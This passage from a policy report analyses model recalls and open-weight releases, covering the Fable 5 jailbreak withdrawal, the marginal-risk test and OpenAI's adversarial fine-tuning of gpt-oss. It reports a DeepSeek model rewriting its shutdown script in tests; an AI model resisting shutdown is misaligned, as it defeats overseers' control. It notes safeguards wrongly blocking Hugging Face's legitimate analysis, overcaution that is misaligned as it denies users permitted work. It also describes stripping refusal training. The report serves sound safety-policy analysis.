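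| **Standard of proof** | Faulty behaviour that many users had seen | A demonstrated jailbreak, with no public evidence of harm |
| **Cost to users** | Days of flattering and sometimes harmful answers; almost nothing from the withdrawal itself | About 19 days without Fable 5, then more wrongly blocked requests |

Both withdrawals were quick, but the faults were unusually easy to detect. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in their own conversations and complained about it. Amazon's researchers were looking for jailbreaks and reported what they found. A criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to tell anyone, so the developer may learn of it only after an attack.

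OpenAI waited for evidence from real use because its default was to keep the update running. The government acted on a possible danger and made Anthropic show that the models were safe enough to return, which is how a safety gate works. Withdrawing a model on weaker evidence can be right if *H* is large enough, but this withdrawal could prevent little harm if criminals could get the same answers from other models.

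The jailbreak does even less to explain the order on Mythos 5. Its users already had the model without most of Fable's safeguards, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. The government was separately worried about who those users were. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, to a list of partners that officials had approved. The NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable's launch. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had also played a part.

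A narrower correction might have addressed both concerns with less harm. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity question to the weaker Opus 4.8 while it built the classifier, and removed the disputed partners from Mythos 5. Instead, people who used Fable for writing or research lost it because of a cybersecurity problem, and defenders lost Mythos while repairing their systems. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage.

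The order also made American models look less dependable. The European Union had gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). US senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers may avoid relying on American models for critical work if the government can suspend a model without notice and under unpublished rules. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for models that people use over the internet.

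Anthropic did not object to government withdrawals in principle, and it wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear, public standards. But it argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. A low threshold could also lead a company to keep quiet about a small flaw in its partner's model, for fear that reporting it would shut the model down, and give a rival a reason to exaggerate the flaw.

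Few customers could have come to depend on either model, because both had been public for less than a week when their withdrawal began. A fault that appeared after a year would be much harder to correct. By then a hospital or a bank might have built the model into its daily work, and staff might no longer remember how to manage without it.

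## Open weights: releases that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because each model ran on computers its developer controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. In the earlier example, a developer able to withdraw a model quickly enough could accept a 50% chance of harm, but one that cannot withdraw it at all should accept no more than about 9%.

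### What publishing the weights changes

A developer can ask websites to stop offering the weights, but users can keep and share existing copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developer also cannot see what people do with those copies. The developer therefore cannot ban someone who misuses the model, or count failures in real use as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Companies that run open models for customers could do some monitoring, but nobody can monitor a model on a private machine. Restrictions on who may use the weights are also hard to enforce, as Meta found in March 2023 with its first LLaMA model.

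Developers cannot rely on safeguards once they publish a model's weights. Misuse classifiers stay on the developer's servers, and users can remove the refusal training built into the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the think tank CFG report that after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for ordinary work, according to CFG's report *Beyond the binary*.

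ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. Anyone who downloads such a model and runs it at home does so without those filters.

In 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that a model was dangerous, they added safeguards and released it. That option is mostly unavailable for open weights, so a developer in doubt has to publish the model, wait, or offer it only on its own servers.

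But the loss of control has an advantage for users. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for all customers worldwide. A hospital or a foreign government that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it whatever the developer or the US government decided.

### The marginal-risk test

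Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test for judging open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and older technology. The table shows how they applied it to two kinds of misuse in early 2024.

| Step | Searching software for flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Threat:** who would do what? | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures without consent |
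| **2. Existing risk** without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photo editors and simpler AI tools already existed, and one online bot had made over 100,000 such images |
| **3. Existing defences** | Defenders use the same tools, add layers of security and pay for reports of flaws | Online platforms can take images down, but the software runs on home computers |
| **4. Added risk** from open models | No known case of attackers succeeding this way | Non-experts can make images of specific people, and real people have suffered |
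| **5. Ease of defence** against the added risk | AI helps defenders too, and they have better access to their own systems | Nobody can stop the models spreading, though action against specialised versions and the images is possible |
| **6. Uncertainty and assumptions** | Defenders must keep getting good tools and using them | Released models will stay in use whatever later models do |
| **Result** | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

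The test helps separate questions that people often argue about together. An open model that can explain how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia already explains it. A new tool for fraud adds less risk if email filters catch its messages as easily as those written by people.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not call them wrong. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. They must complete all six steps to make the case, and the developer can publish in the meantime.

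The steps do not require that arrangement. A regulator could instead ask the developer to complete all six before releasing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not a complete method for release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers. They also left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the steps are sound regardless, but these affiliations are a reason to look closely at the ratings.

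The rating for software flaws now looks outdated. It rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but two years later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it feared such a change. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals use open models, but to show marginal risk, CrowdStrike would also need evidence that the attacks would have failed or been fewer with other tools.

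### American policy since 2024

The US government reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies and smaller models, and from open models already in circulation. After reading 332 public comments, it found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

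NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* presents the choice of restricting, monitoring or promoting open weights. NTIA chose monitoring and wanted the government to remain able to restrict some models later. A government that applied a safety gate could have accepted all of NTIA's findings and still held back the models, since nobody had shown that they were safe either.

NTIA recognized that proof that a model is too dangerous to release may arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. It therefore suggested watching the leading closed models for early warnings. Such a warning came within a year. NTIA had written that no current model gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did, but in May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 did.

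By 2026, officials were intervening in releases of closed models. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported in June that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to users the government approved. But in August the administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cited unnamed sources who said this exempted Chinese models, while Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that it exempted American ones. Both accounts fit a rule that covers only closed American models, as Xinhua's sources described it.

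The government was therefore most cautious about the models that developers could still withdraw. This makes sense only while open models are much less dangerous than closed ones. They may have been in the summer of 2026. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, even the recent Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot was far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks. Xinhua adds that the government might review open models later if their abilities jumped. But unless the developer submits the model before release, the government will learn of the jump only after the weights are public.

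Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both kinds of model. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning them all. A ban could keep American companies from building on a model, but criminals who already had copies would probably keep them.

China may end up with the stricter policy. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and possibly limiting the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. Because people abroad can download published weights, a developer could hardly publish the weights of a model covered by the ban without violating it.

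### How small increases add up

The main objection to the marginal-risk test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% a year and every new open model raises it by a fifth, a reviewer might reasonably call each increase small. But the chance would be 0.6% a year after 10 releases and 3.8% after 20, or 38 times the original figure, without anyone having decided to accept a risk that high.

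Supporters of the test can reply that by the twentieth release, the first 19 models are already public. Holding back the last one prevents only the last 20% increase in risk, and people lose whatever good that model would have done. The fifth step of the test also takes better defences into account. If defenders reduced the risk by 15% between releases, each release would leave it only 2% higher than the one before, and after 20 releases the risk would be about 0.15%.

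The reply about defences depends on defenders keeping up, and somebody has to check that they do. The first reply is correct for a developer considering one release, but a series of such decisions can add up to too much risk even when each is correct by itself. OpenAI's clause allowing weaker safeguards after a rival's release has the same problem. A fixed ceiling on total risk would solve it, because any release that pushed the total above the ceiling would fail, however little risk it added. NTIA also rejected the idea that publishing an unsafe model is wise merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

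### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, its first release of language model weights since GPT-2. The larger of the two versions has 117 billion parameters and fits on one high-end processor, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI delayed the release in July to run more safety tests and published the weights on 5 August.

OpenAI's tests took into account that others can alter an open model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff trained private versions of gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build an equivalent model from scratch.

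OpenAI then asked whether the altered model reached the High level in its Preparedness Framework, and whether it was much more dangerous than existing open models. To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

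In cybersecurity, it did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when studying software on a private machine, but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

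The second answer was less clear. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models in biology. It was clearly ahead on one of four tests, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on another, and about level with Kimi K2 on a third. On the remaining test, the differences were within the margin of error. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that it scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1 on average. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

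Most of the known biases in this comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. OpenAI trained only its own model to do harm, so the rival models could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest. But the test may still have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because the training data were limited and the software tools around the model were simple. Methods for improving a model also advance after its weights are public. OpenAI can retest a hosted model and tighten its safeguards, but anyone who finds a better way to train gpt-oss can apply it to the copy they already have.

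OpenAI had also tried a safeguard that is harder to remove. It filtered dangerous material from the model's early training data and roughly halved the amount of some biological data. This had no visible effect on the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut.

### What the reviewers changed

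METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. They saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details, and could question its authors for an hour. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked highly urgent. OpenAI clarified what resources it assumed an attacker would have, added training data on laboratory problems, and built a new test whose answers were not online.

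OpenAI refused three urgent recommendations. The most important was to use stronger supporting software in all the tests, which might have raised the worst-case estimate. OpenAI expected little gain, and its partial trials support that, since none of the extra cybersecurity methods it tried added more than four percentage points. It also kept a laboratory test that the reviewers considered unrealistic and declined to study how attackers might combine open and closed models.

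The Safety Advisory Group decided that even the altered model was below the High threshold, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. This was a real gate in one sense, because OpenAI had looked for the strongest evidence against release and published what it found. But the reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI set both the threshold and the comparison.

Özcan and colleagues call that comparison "a moving target", and OpenAI's own account supports this. At first, the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1. During the review, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both. It relied on them when it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology. The release now looked safer even though gpt-oss had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels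 without any one of them making a clear jump. The finding that gpt-oss was below High is therefore the better justification for publishing it, because it did not depend on what rivals had released.

### What other developers test and publish

Few developers of open models have published anything comparable. CFG notes that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework does not commit Meta to publishing one. France's Mistral had a framework for screening users' inputs but no further tests of capability. Input screening helps little once people run the model themselves, because they can leave the screening out.

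The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026. It found published safety test results for only 31, and for only nine by the time of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. None of the major developers had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies, which included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, may have run tests privately. The count also covers closed models and many older or minor ones, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies. The review did not include Xiaomi.

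Outsiders can fill some of the gap, but usually after release. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a recent DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's public service, without the company's help. The group found that safety controls had improved since earlier versions, but serious faults remained.

Chinese developers became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August. Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

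Reducing an ability can protect an open model better than training it to refuse, provided the ability is gone and not just suppressed. OpenAI's experiment is mildly encouraging, since extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But gpt-oss had already had extensive general training, and a model whose developer deliberately removed a skill might relearn it more easily.

DeepSeek made the most formal change on 3 December, when it published a policy requiring separate approvals for a model's hosted service and its open weights. ChinaTechNews says the company will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. The comparison with closed models could be too lenient. If a closed model has the same dangerous skill but its developer blocks and monitors its use, releasing an open model gives attackers unrestricted access they did not have before. Wallace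 and colleagues partly avoided this problem by treating o3 without refusals as the most an attacker could get from a closed model, and by comparing gpt-oss with open models separately.

### What a hold on a closed model achieves

If someone else will publish an equivalent model anyway, keeping a model closed only delays misuse. The length of that delay is uncertain. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Özcan and colleagues later put the difference in performance at about 15%, which does not translate into months.

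The gap also varies by skill. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although it was well behind in cybersecurity. A developer worried about one danger therefore needs to know the gap in the relevant skill, because an overall ranking could badly mislead it. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

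Assume that misuse of a closed model would be spread evenly over two years and that an open equivalent would do the same damage. If the open model arrives 5 months after the closed model could have been released, even a permanent hold on the closed model would prevent at most 21% of the harm. If it arrives after 22 months, the hold would prevent up to 92%. But a shorter lag also means that honest users lose less from the hold, because they get the open model sooner. A short lag is therefore a weaker argument for releasing the closed model than it first appears.

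Whether a few months matter depends on what people do with them. Mozilla used early access to Mythos to fix flaws in Firefox, and those fixes will remain in place when attackers get a similar model. Against biological weapons, a few months might allow somewhat tighter checks on synthetic DNA orders, but not much more. Holding a model back may also lengthen the lag if rivals learn from the outputs of released models. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block this use, among others.

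### The case for openness

The clearest benefit of open weights is to research. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they need the same version to repeat an experiment, but a company may retire that version from its own service. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model's safeguards can also prevent some research, including research on harmful speech. Studying how a model acquired a bias may require its training data as well as its weights.

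Openness also spreads power. Few universities or small companies could pay the roughly $6 million that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost at early 2024 cloud prices, but many could adapt the finished models. A bank or hospital can run an open model without sending private records to anyone. Users can also decide how a model should behave instead of accepting one company's rules. Open models do much less to reduce concentration among AI chip makers, since people still need chips to run them.

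Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good example of the argument from defence. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the company's analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. Vetted access to closed models could solve the same problem, but only for organisations that had enrolled before they needed help. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument for open weights in a letter that month, urging policymakers not to prohibit them while accepting that they carry "real and distinct risks".

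The Decoder notes that most of the large backers had a business interest in open models, and that many wanted to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. The New York Times reported that both companies, which were losing business to cheaper Chinese models, were privately lobbying for restrictions on those models, although OpenAI had signed the letter.

### Proposals for graded openness

Most open models do not need a gate as strict as the one OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. CFG therefore proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Government institutes such as UK AISI would set the risk thresholds and test methods, so that one company could not publish what another considered too dangerous. The burden of proof would shift to the developer only for the most capable models.

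For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. This would let selected universities do research that a hosted service does not allow. It would be a poor way to contain a dangerous model, because one leak would make the weights public for good, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A safer arrangement would let researchers inspect the weights on the developer's computers without taking a copy, though they would depend on the developer's permission.

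A developer could also offer a model on its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. The delay would have option value because the developer could learn how people used the model while still able to withdraw it. DeepSeek's separate approvals would allow such a delay, but the policy would need a minimum wait to guarantee it. Hosting would reveal ordinary faults better than dangers that appear only when someone alters the model, so the developer would still have to test an altered version, as OpenAI did. It would also have to be willing to keep the weights private if the results were bad, even after promising its customers an open model.
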